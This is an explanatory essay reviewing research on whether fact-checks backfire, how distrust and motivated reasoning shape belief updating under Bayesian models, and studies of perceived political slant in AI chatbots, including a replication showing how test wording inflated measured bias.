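*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports the largest search for backfire, with more than 10,100 people in five experiments. It tested corrections on 52 polarized issues, where backfire should be most likely. None of the corrections backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. According to an account quoted in Collins's *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, people responded more strongly to corrections that suited their politics, but unwelcome corrections did not push their beliefs in the opposite direction.

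An earlier draft of Wood and Porter's paper, which covered 36 issues and 8,100 people, found a single backfire, on Iraq's weapons (Poynter, 2016). Nyhan and Reifler had first seen the effect on the same issue, so it probably wasn't just bad luck in sampling. Wood and Porter also tried a simpler phrasing of that correction, and the final paper reports no backfire on any issue. This makes explanations based on conservatives in general look unlikely, and suggests something peculiar about how people read that one item.

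Other attempts to find a backfire effect have mostly failed too. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler on vaccines and did not find the effect. *Processing political misinformation*, a study of claims made by Donald Trump, found no backfire in either of its two experiments. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, both supporters and opponents moved towards the reports' conclusions, whatever those were.

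Nyhan has since come to mostly agree. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the original finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

### Does repeating a myth make people believe it?

The experiments above tested for *worldview backfire*, in which a correction threatens something people care about. Psychologists have also worried about *familiarity backfire*, which doesn't require anyone to be defensive. People are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before (the illusory truth effect). A correction such as "the vaccine will not alter your DNA" repeats the idea that it might, and a reader who later remembers the idea but forgets the "not" could come to believe it.

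This fear led to widespread advice that fact-checkers should avoid repeating myths, but the evidence for it was thin. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the advice largely to an unpublished experiment in which people read a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts and had become less favourable towards the vaccine.

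An experiment published by Pluviano and colleagues in 2017, with 120 participants and a similar list of vaccine myths, seemed to confirm the danger. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated it with 380 people in Britain, using the same ten myths and facts but replacing single questions with sets of seven. They also added a condition that should have backfired even more, in which participants saw only the myths, each labelled as a myth. Neither list left people with more misconceptions than a control group that read about medical errors, either immediately or a week later. The list of myths and facts reduced misconceptions.

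The risk might be greater when a correction introduces people to a claim they have never heard. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found a small backfire of this kind in its first experiment, but the pattern did not hold generally. Later experiments used a harsher test, in which people read a denial of something nobody had suggested. In one invented news story, a football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman explains that this is not because of a failed drug test. In the first of these experiments, with 276 people, those who read the denial were no more likely to blame drugs than those whose story never mentioned drugs. A second experiment, with 604 people, found no backfire after a week either.

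### How noise can look like backfire

Backfire is rare, but careful researchers kept reporting it, partly because people don't give the same answer every time they are asked the same question.

Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, and a correction lowers everybody's belief by exactly one point. Nobody has backfired. But each rating also contains some random error, because people hesitate between two numbers or have never really thought about the subject. If the error has a standard deviation of *σ* and the correction lowers belief by *k* points, the share of people whose second rating is at least two points *higher* than their first is

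$$P(\text{rise of 2 or more}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2 + k}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes that people's real beliefs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and ignores rounding and the ends of the scale. Reliability is the correlation to expect between two ratings of the same claim by the same people when nothing has happened in between.

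| Reliability of the question | Rise of 2 or more, no correction | Rise of 2 or more, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 (*σ* = 0.5) | 0.2% | practically 0% |
| 0.80 (*σ* = 1) | 8% | 2% |
| 0.50 (*σ* = 2) | 24% | 14% |

On the least reliable question, belief rose in about one in seven of the people who were corrected, but it rose in an even larger share of those who weren't. The rise is therefore not evidence that the correction backfired.

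Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found no claim for which belief rose significantly more often with a correction than without one. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans, participants rated 21 false claims, on topics from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite is mostly meat. One group read a correction after each claim, and a control group didn't. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose by two or more points in 13% of cases with a correction and 24% without. In the second, the figures were 14% and 25% (the paper's text reverses these two figures, but its statistics make the order clear).

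Some claims seemed to backfire much more than others, with rates among corrected participants from about 3% to 34%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured each claim's reliability, meaning how consistently the control group rated it, and compared that with the backfire rate in the corrected group. The correlations were −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so claims that people rated less consistently appeared to backfire more. A claim's perceived importance made no detectable difference. Claims that people believed strongly beforehand were, if anything, less likely to backfire, whereas they should be more likely to if backfire comes from a threatened worldview. Unfamiliar claims did have higher backfire rates, but people also rated them less consistently, and unfamiliarity explained little more once reliability was taken into account.

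Noise matters less for averages because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they cancel less fully in small groups. Suppose a researcher uses the least reliable question in the table to compare 15 conservatives who saw a correction with 15 who didn't. Even if the correction lowers everyone's belief by a point, the corrected group's average will be higher about one time in six. A researcher who checks several subgroups therefore has a good chance of finding one in which the correction appears to raise belief, though most such results won't be statistically significant. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that every worldview backfire they know of came from a subgroup, and that the subgroups have differed from study to study. In an earlier review, they found that single-question measures produced 81% of reported backfires but made up only half of the measures reviewed.

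Corrections could still backfire for some people. If one person in fifty believed a claim more because of the correction, the experiment could not distinguish them from the 13% whose ratings rose anyway. Some ratings may also be inconsistent because people have no settled opinion, rather than because the question is bad.

### Do corrections work at all for science?

Even if corrections rarely make things worse, they might have no effect. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed to find this for scientific misinformation in a 2023 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier experiments. They wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk it were "on average, not successful". Chan put it more strongly in a press release, *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful* (2023), saying that people believed the misinformation as much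 after the debunking as before.

The result depends on an unusual definition of success. Suppose people rate the claim that eating ants cures COVID at 10 out of 100 on average. A fake article raises this to 50, and a correction brings it down to 30. The 20-point drop is the *correction effect*, and the 20 points that remain above the original rating are the *persistence effect*. Chan and Albarracín gave persistence a minus sign and averaged the two, so this correction would score zero.

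Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. When Simmons separated the two effects, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and 0.39 standard deviations of the misinformation's effect remained. At face value, corrections undid slightly more than half of that effect, although Simmons warns against relying on either number because the experiments differ so much. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and attributes the reported average of 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero, to "inappropriate pooling".

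In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never suggested that corrections had no effect. They estimate the effect of correction alone at 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. An effect of that size would leave about 65% of corrected people believing the claim less than the average uncorrected person does. But they use "debunking" to mean showing a claim to be false, and they don't count merely weakening it as success. On their scale, zero means that as much misinformation survived as the correction removed, and a negative score is a "backfiring effect", which is very different from the backfire that Nyhan and Reifler described. If the correction in the example had lowered belief only to 35, it would have scored −5 and counted as a backfire, even though belief had fallen by 15 points.

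Chan and Albarracin had a reasonable motive for combining the effects. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, so using both kinds let them include more studies in their main analysis, which asked what makes corrections work better or worse. They also found signs that researchers are less likely to publish experiments in which corrections fail, so 0.39 may be too high. But we still can't tell from the combined score whether a correction changes belief.

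The two sides even disagree about how much confusion the paper caused. By Butler and colleagues' count, 18 of 52 papers cited it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing, while Chan and Albarracin count six.

Other work supports the view that corrections help with science. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the original null result from the same data, but found a significant effect when they analyzed the data in some other ways. A meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), found that texts that state and refute a misconception do consistently better than texts that don't. The researchers may also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Two weeks after it appeared, Albarracín and Swire-Thompson, one of the critics, both co-wrote a joint statement, *Using Psychological Science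 to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

The correction effect shows which way beliefs move, and both sides agree that it is positive. The persistence effect shows how far people still are from the truth. Chan and Albarracin are right that that remaining gap can matter more in practice, because a small drop in belief may not change what anyone does.

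### How long corrections last

People forget, whereas under Bayes' rule an update lasts until new evidence comes in. In the experiments with invented news stories, when a story gave a false cause and then corrected it, the correction reduced people's reliance on that cause by 0.89 standard deviations immediately, but by only 0.39 among those tested a week later. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, less than a tenth of the original effect would be left after three weeks.

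Swire-Thompson and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Three weeks after reading the corrections, people still rated the false claims about 1.2 standard deviations lower than the control group had on first seeing them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because averaging over 21 claims removes much of the noise and makes any effect look larger in standard deviations. The study also used real-world claims, and each correction came with an explanation and a reputable source, which people may remember better than one line in a story about a footballer. The rate of fading therefore seems to vary too much with the material to quote a single half-life for corrections.

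A correction whose effect fades can also be mistaken for one that backfires. If belief drops from 6 to 3 after a correction and rises to 5 a month later, a researcher who compares only the last two measurements will see an increase. Ecker and colleagues say that many supposed demonstrations of familiarity backfire were actually cases of fading.

The effects of fact-checks often wear off or fail to accumulate, while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims. Nyhan thinks this fading helps explain why false beliefs last so long even when corrections don't backfire. Forgetting can also undo disagreement. If Ann and Ben both forgot a verdict that had widened the gap between them, they would drift back to their original views and the gap would shrink.

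### What this means for a single report

A single "false" can raise belief only in someone who thinks the source is anti-reliable, so widespread backfire would suggest that many people see fact-checkers this way. The effect Nyhan and Reifler reported would require a rather extreme version of this view. If 32% and 64% were one person's credences before and after the correction, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.8. That person would have to think the Associated Press was nearly four times as likely to report that Iraq had no weapons if it had them as if it didn't.

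The later experiments give little sign that many people think like this. They don't show that people trust fact-checkers much, because even slight trust would move belief in the right direction. An average can also hide a minority who do think like this. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, and a "false" verdict has a ratio of 1/3 for nine people in ten and 1.5 for the tenth. The nine fall to 0.25 and the tenth rises to 0.60, but the average still falls to 0.29. Breaking the results down by ideology, as Wood and Porter did, would reveal such a minority only if it made up a large part of one political group.

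Some researchers still think backfire happens under narrow conditions. Swire-Thompson and colleagues list several worth testing properly, such as when a belief is closely tied to a person's identity or when a correction feels acutely threatening. Velez and Liu found that arguments polarized people only when the arguments were vitriolic, which fits the second condition. An AI fact-checker may risk backfire more by using hostile wording than by giving an unwelcome verdict.

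Corrections may also backfire because people are suspicious of the correction itself. In the last of the experiments with invented stories, the researchers chose denials that people would doubt, such as a government spokesperson ruling out one particular cause of a budget deficit. In their written answers, participants who read these denials mentioned the denied cause more often than those who read no denial. The effect did not appear on rating scales, so it may not be real. But it would fit the single-report model, because officials seldom deny something unless there is a reason to bring it up. A chatbot that labels a post "false" after a user asks about it gives readers much less reason for that suspicion, since the claim is already in front of them.

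## Do people who distrust a fact-checker learn less from it?

Most of the experiments on corrections compared people by party, whereas the models are about trust in the source. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, people who distrust a fact-checker should still move toward its verdict, but by less. If an unreliable fact-checker would say "false" half the time whether or not the claim is true, a "false" verdict should lower someone's belief in the claim from 0.50 to 0.10 if their trust in the fact-checker is 0.8, but only to 0.40 if it is 0.2. The model also predicts that people will trust a fact-checker less after it gives a verdict they find hard to believe.

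### Warning labels

Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT tested the first prediction on 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), they first asked 1,000 people eight questions about trust, such as how often professional fact-checkers check the news fairly. The answers predicted whether people would choose to see warning labels in a later task. People further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. According to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), this was true whether the fact-checking organisations leaned right or left.

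In the 21 experiments that followed, participants saw between 12 and 36 true and false headlines. A randomly chosen group saw warnings like Facebook's on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings. In ten experiments, participants were asked how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven, how willing they were to share them. The table shows how the warnings changed the answers, relative to the group without warnings.

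| | Belief in labelled headlines | Willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −27.6% | −24.6% |
| People with low trust in fact-checkers | −12.9% | −16.7% |

The labels worked even for the quarter of people who trusted fact-checkers least, and Rand reports no sign of backfire. This matches the model's prediction that people who distrust a fact-checker update their beliefs in the same direction as others, but by less.

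Even the average participant changes their belief only a little. Suppose people give a false headline a probability of 0.40 when it has no label. A label would lower this to 0.29 for the average participant, which corresponds to a trust of 0.24 in the model, and to 0.35 for distrustful participants, which corresponds to a trust of 0.11. These figures are rough because an accuracy rating isn't exactly a probability.

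Starting beliefs could explain some of the difference, though they probably aren't the main reason. The same likelihood ratio produces a smaller percentage fall in someone who was more confident to begin with. But distrustful people with a trust of 0.24 would have to start with a belief of about 0.77 to fall by only 12.9%, which seems very high for false headlines.

Martel and Rand randomized the labels but couldn't randomize trust. People who distrust fact-checkers may also pay less attention to labels, or differ in some other way that affects how much they learn. So the experiments show that distrustful people learn less, but not that distrust is the reason.

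### Why labels work on people who say they distrust them

People who say they distrust fact-checkers may still think fact-checkers are usually right. One of Martel and Rand's five explanations is that people trust fact-checkers' skills but object to how they choose what to check. Suppose Karl thinks they label 30% of false Republican claims "false" but only 5% of false Democratic ones, and that they mislabel 1% of true claims on each side. He has good reason to call them biased. But by his own estimates, a "false" label on a Republican claim is very strong evidence that the claim is false, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.30 = 1/30. Karl's answer to a general question about fairness would show that he distrusts fact-checkers, but not how strong he considers this evidence.

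A second explanation is that some Republicans say they distrust fact-checkers because their party's leaders do. Martel and Rand found that Republicans who knew more about the news were especially distrustful compared with Democrats. People who follow the news closely would have heard more of their leaders' criticism of fact-checkers, although they may also have seen more fact-checks they thought were unfair.

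People can also doubt fact-checkers in general but accept a particular check. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated how trustworthy they found individual fact-checks of social media posts. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings averaged 0.56 among Trump supporters and 0.64 among Biden supporters. This gap is modest, and Trump supporters rated most of the checks as at least somewhat trustworthy.

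The other two explanations don't require people to trust the label. A warning may prompt them to look at the headline again and notice that it seems dubious. Researchers could test this by putting warnings on true headlines. People who rely on the label should then believe those headlines less, while people who only look more closely mostly shouldn't. People may also avoid sharing a labelled headline to protect their reputation, whether or not they believe it. This fits the results fairly well, since distrustful people showed about two thirds of the average effect on sharing but less than half of the average effect on belief.

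### If both parties move equally, are the models wrong?

A series of randomized trials supports Coppock's hypothesis that people on both political sides move by about the same amount, although the models seem to predict that fact-checks will move Republicans less if they trust fact-checkers less. In COVID experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues (2025), guidance and information also moved people by similar amounts regardless of party, when they had any effect. In one of these experiments, in October 2022, the researchers told people how contagious they could be and measured whether they intended to get a booster.

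Evidence from outside the United States also shows people moving towards the facts. In September and October 2020, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, randomly assigning who saw them. George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation* reports that the checks reduced false beliefs and that the effect lasted for some time. A country's average could still hide a large difference between people who trust its fact-checkers and people who don't.

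Equal changes in belief among supporters of the two parties don't refute the models, partly because party is a poor measure of trust. If we treat the ratings of 0.56 and 0.64 as levels of trust in the model, a verdict of "false" would lower a Trump supporter's belief in a claim from 0.50 to 0.22 and a Biden supporter's from 0.50 to 0.18. An experiment would need many participants to distinguish a fall of 28 points from one of 32. The difference should be even smaller when the evidence is an argument or facts that readers can judge for themselves.

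The choice of scale matters too. Suppose Ann falls from 0.50 to 0.40 after a verdict and Ben falls from 0.90 to 0.80. They moved in parallel on the probability scale, but Ann's likelihood ratio was 2/3 and Ben's was 4/9, so Ben took the verdict as stronger evidence. In the model, her trust is 0.20 and his is 0.38. If Ben had used Ann's ratio, he would have fallen only to 0.86. Many persuasion experiments measure support for a policy, which has no obvious conversion to a probability or log odds.

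This makes the models hard to refute with party averages. A better test would measure people's trust in the specific source and their credence in the specific claim before the verdict. If people with very different levels of trust then changed their credence by the same amount in log odds, that would be evidence against the models.

### Distrust and motivated reasoning can look the same

Even if distrustful people do move less, they may not be reasoning well. They may have found the verdict unwelcome and looked for an excuse to discount it. Michael Thaler writes motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds amounts to

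$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{motive factor}$$

where the motive factor is 1 for an impartial person and above 1 for someone who would like the claim to be true.

Suppose Ann's confidence in a claim falls from 0.70 to 0.61 after a fact-checker rates it "false". She may be impartial with a trust of 0.2, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2/3. Or she may have a trust of 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1/3, and multiply it by a motive factor of 2 because she wants the claim to be true. Both produce the same fall, so we can't tell from it which is right. With a trust of 0.5 and a motive factor above 3, she would become *more* confident in the claim without thinking the fact-checker is anti-reliable.

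If Ann only doubts the fact-checker, a record of correct answers should win her over, as it did in the earlier example of 20 claims. A good record might help much less if the conclusion itself bothers her.

Researchers have often tried to separate the two by checking whether people respond more to welcome news than to unwelcome news. But people usually also had reason to expect the welcome news, and a Bayesian should find a source more credible when it reports something plausible. Thaler (2020) notes in *The Fake News Effect* that earlier experiments gave mixed results, and that researchers including Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have argued that unmotivated explanations such as lazy thinking matter much more.

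Thaler's experiment removes the problem of plausibility by tailoring the news to each person. Participants answered questions such as what the US murder rate was at the end of Obama's presidency, giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying that the right answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants estimated the probability that it came from True News.

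An impartial person should learn nothing about the source from this message. They gave "higher" and "lower" equal chances, so True News and Fake News were equally likely to send either one. In the earlier trust formula, *c* and *u* are both 0.5, so *c*/*u* is 1.

But the 987 participants who passed the attention checks did respond to a message's political implications. Those who preferred one party rated messages that suited it about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger for stronger partisans. Ratings of messages about neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

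This is good evidence that people trust welcome news more than they should, but the effect on their answers was moderate. Half the participants could revise their guess after the message. Thaler scored each of these participants' responses as 1 if the guess moved in the direction of the message, −1 if it moved the opposite way and 0 if it didn't change. The average score was 0.66, and it was only about 0.12 higher for welcome messages than for unwelcome ones, so people usually moved in the direction of unwelcome messages too.

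When Thaler adjusted for how truthful each person thought the message was, the difference between welcome and unwelcome messages shrank from about 0.12 to 0.02. So motivated reasoning seems to have worked mainly by changing whom people trusted. This makes it harder to interpret any study that explains unequal learning by unequal trust, because the trust may itself be motivated.

Little and Nunnari (2025) looked for motivated reasoning in a different way and didn't find it. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people get information doesn't affect what they end up believing. But if learning that their party supports a proposal makes people read everything else about it differently, the party's position should affect them more when they hear it first. In their first study, they gave people real endorsements of ballot propositions, either before or after other information about the propositions.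 Several tests showed no sign that the endorsements changed how people processed the other information.

The two results may be compatible. Thaler's participants knew nothing about the source of a message and had been told that it might always lie, so they had little to judge the message by except how they felt about the answer. Ballot propositions come with facts, and many voters don't care much whether they pass. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) also finds that people who trust institutions more show less motivated reasoning, so motivated reasoning and distrust seem hard to separate. Someone who learns little from a fact-check may well both distrust fact-checkers and dislike the verdict.

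### When distrust seems to reverse the step

Cook and Lewandowsky (2016), in *Rational Irrationality*, found a possible exception to the rule that distrust makes people move less toward a source's claim but doesn't push them away from it. They showed some of their 325 American and 400 Australian participants a short text and graphic explaining that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and compared them with participants who hadn't seen it. The message increased Australians' acceptance of human-caused warming, most of all among supporters of free markets. Among Americans, it worked less well the more strongly people supported free markets, and the strongest supporters who saw it accepted human-caused warming less than equally strong supporters who hadn't.

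These Americans didn't reject the message. Across both countries, people who hadn't seen it estimated on average that 57% of climate scientists agreed, compared with 91% among those who had. Among Americans, the estimate rose by about the same amount whatever people thought of free markets. The strongest free-market supporters seem to have accepted that scientists agreed and taken the agreement as a reason for suspicion.

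The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model to the answers, with trust in climate scientists as the background factor. The table shows the model's probabilities for someone who distrusts the scientists.

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a consensus if humans cause warming | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Chance of a consensus if they don't | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood ratio of a consensus | 0.05 | 1.9 |

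In this model, distrustful Americans treat climate scientists as anti-reliable, so they take a consensus as evidence against warming, while distrustful Australians still count it as weak evidence for warming. The single-report model requires this difference in direction.

Cook and Lewandowsky focus on the figure of 0.84, which they interpret as an expectation that scientists would collude to fake a consensus. But that expectation alone wouldn't reverse the step, because scientists who wanted to fake a consensus would presumably announce one whether or not warming was real, which would make the ratio about 1. The reversal also requires the figure of 0.04, which means that distrusted scientists would almost never agree on warming if it were real. If that figure were also 0.84, the model's strongest free-market supporters would become slightly more convinced of human-caused warming. Few people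 both distrust climate scientists and accept that humans cause warming, so the data probably provide little information about the 0.04 figure.

The reversal is also uncertain. The effects were small, and the test of whether free-market views changed the response differently in the two countries was borderline for acceptance of warming (p = 0.06). Cook and Lewandowsky fitted a straight line to each group. If the message's effect faded to zero among strong free-market supporters, the lines could still cross and suggest a reversal. They acknowledge that a 2015 experiment by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, which used a shorter message, found that American conservatives moved towards the consensus more than liberals did.

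The same experiment also provides evidence on the second prediction, that trust should fall after an unwelcome message. Cook and Lewandowsky report that trust in climate scientists fell among Americans who strongly supported free markets, but the test for this pattern across the two countries was far from significant (p = 0.34). Together with Thaler's finding that people trusted unwelcome messages less, this suggests that trust falls as predicted, though the evidence is weaker than it is for the labels.

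### Dorst's objection

The philosopher Kevin Dorst objects that models like these leave out a central feature of polarization, which is that people can often predict their own. A Bayesian's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*.

For example, in an earlier section, Ann gave a claim a probability of 0.70 and thought the AI was slanted towards saying "false". A "false" would lower her to 0.65 and a "true" would raise her to 0.93. She expects a "false" with a probability of 0.82 and a "true" with a probability of 0.18, and the average is

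$$0.82 \times 0.65 + 0.18 \times 0.93 = 0.70$$

So Ann can predict that she will probably become a little less confident, but she can't expect to become less confident on average. Changing her trust or her suspicions would change the numbers, but her average confidence after the verdict would still be expected to equal her confidence now. The same is true of her trust in the AI. If she is sure that any verdict it gives will make her trust it less, she should trust it less already.

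In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarization must be irrational on the standard Bayesian assumptions, even if people have different standards of evidence. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* describes one of his examples. A young man assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the claims that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety, and he treats the two as unrelated. He therefore assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claims being both true or both false. He also knows that he is about to form political opinions, and that nearly everyone who does becomes either a Republican who accepts both claims or a Democrat who rejects both.

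Suppose he ends up at 0.9 on both claims or at 0.1 on both. Either way, his credence that the claims are both true or both false rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. He can predict this rise, which violates the martingale property.

One reply is that he shouldn't have treated the claims as unrelated. If he thinks one party tends to be right about everything, he already links the two claims and should start well above 0.5. But if he thinks people adopt their party's views mainly to fit in, he has no reason to link the claims, and his forecast is just a prediction that he will reason badly.

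It also matters who makes the prediction. When an AI labels ten claims in a row "false", as in the earlier example, we can predict that Ann will lose trust in it, but she can't, because only we know in advance what it will say. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that ideal Bayesians can polarize even with an endless stream of shared evidence. Dorst's objection doesn't refute results of this kind, and *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* concedes that standard models can account for some kinds of predictable polarization. Those models can't account for people who correctly expect their own views to drift and are rational to let them.

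Dorst's own solution is that evidence is often *ambiguous*, meaning it isn't obvious how to respond to it. Suppose Ann reads an argument against her view and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it contains a flaw. If there is a flaw, she has an even chance of spotting it. If she spots one, her credence that the argument is flawed rises to 1. If she doesn't, her credence should fall to 1/3, but she may not know how good she is at spotting flaws, and so may lower it only to 0.45. Her average credence after looking is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.59, so she can expect to drift towards thinking the argument is flawed.

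Looking for flaws still makes Ann more accurate on average. Her average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.18 because the flaws she finds are real. Dorst proves that if rational updating means responding to evidence in ways one can expect to be worthwhile, then predictable polarization can be rational exactly when evidence is ambiguous. Critics can reply that Ann should correct for her limited ability to spot flaws, at least once she notices the drift. A one-word label gives her little to examine for flaws, so this mechanism probably matters more for long arguments than for the warnings that Martel and Rand tested.

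## How reliable are AI sources, and how far do people disagree about it?

Ann's trust of 0.2 in an AI and Ben's of 0.8 were convenient numbers for working through the models. To apply the models to real chatbots, we need to know how much people disagree about their reliability, and whether either low or high trust matches how the chatbots perform.

The number of people who use AI for news doesn't tell us much about how far they trust it. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 13% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they used chatbots to get news. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) cites a March survey in which nearly half of Americans occasionally used AI for news, so the figure seems to depend heavily on the question. People can also use a tool they don't much trust. Sean Westwood,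 whose Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College ran the March survey, told Schaul that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral.

That opinion is only about whether AI in general is neutral. Someone who holds it may still trust Gemini more than ChatGPT, or believe either one about the size of a hospital budget.

### Rating the answers without the brand

Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer measured opinions of particular models, but hid the models' names from respondents. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies. About 10,000 Americans then compared the answers in pairs and judged which way they leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 of these judgements.

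Both Republicans and Democrats thought popular AI models leaned left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that raters saw a left lean in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, which seemed the least. The models from Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, seemed the second most slanted. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that one version of Gemini was rated almost exactly neutral, with no perceived lean on 21 of the 30 topics.

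One question was whether to keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters thought this answer leaned left, and rated one from Gemini as neutral.

In Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, a later run with models released by late summer 2025 gave similar results, except that Grok had become the most left-leaning model. Democrats saw a left lean in three of the five major models. This is fairly good evidence that the lean is real, because people who agree with an answer have little reason to call it slanted in their own favour.

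In the models, disagreement about how strong a slant is does little to polarize people. Suppose a chatbot checks a claim that embarrasses Republicans. A Republican and a Democrat both give the claim a 0.50 probability of being true and the chatbot a 0.5 probability of being reliable. The Republican thinks an unreliable chatbot would call such a claim "true" 80% of the time, while the Democrat thinks 60%. A "true" verdict raises the Republican's belief in the claim to 0.69 and the Democrat's to 0.73. A "false" verdict lowers them to 0.14 and 0.22. The Republican's belief falls further because "false" goes against the stronger slant the Republican suspects.

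The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. The models then used more words like "balance" and "complex", and raters saw less slant, thought the answers were better and trusted them more. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both parties to listen to the same chatbot, but the experiment didn't test whether the answers became more accurate. Hall warns that people may mistake a false answer for a neutral one, or a true answer for a slanted one.

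Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. If people want neutral answers, each side is less likely to end up with its own AI. But people may call an answer unslanted because they agree with it, which would inflate the ratings of "unslanted" answers. Rating a few anonymous answers is also quite different from choosing a chatbot and using it for years.

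### The *Washington Post*'s test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* asked six newer models the same researchers' questions, with answers limited to 30 words. A reporter scored whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports left-only shares of 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude, 40% for Grok and 7% for Gemini. Arya belongs to the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built the model on "conservative principles".

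OpenAI told Schaul that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude. Anthropic's objection proved very important. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test, then removed its unusual features one at a time. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

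| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. A model that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would presumably agree with it. The *Post* also told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted them to argue for one side.

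Some lean remained, however. A model can mention both sides and still favour one, and on a stricter score assigned by other AI models, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29% of Claude's. One of the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol, had agreed with the *Post*'s own labels in 178 of 180 cases, but subtle preferences are harder to judge, and Hall's research found that AI graders often disagree with people about slant. So GPT-5.5 probably did lean left, by much less than the 80% suggests, and Claude leaned less than GPT-5.5.

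The lean also appears on Danish questions. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used a Danish newspaper's candidate quiz from the 2022 election. The test placed the most popular chatbots at or left of centre, and they also tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote.

### How chatbots became a party matter

Wulfsohn (2026) reported the *Post*'s results for Fox News on the day they appeared, in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*. According to the article's summary, ChatGPT "showed left-leaning bias 80% of the time". A reader could easily take that to describe ordinary conversations.

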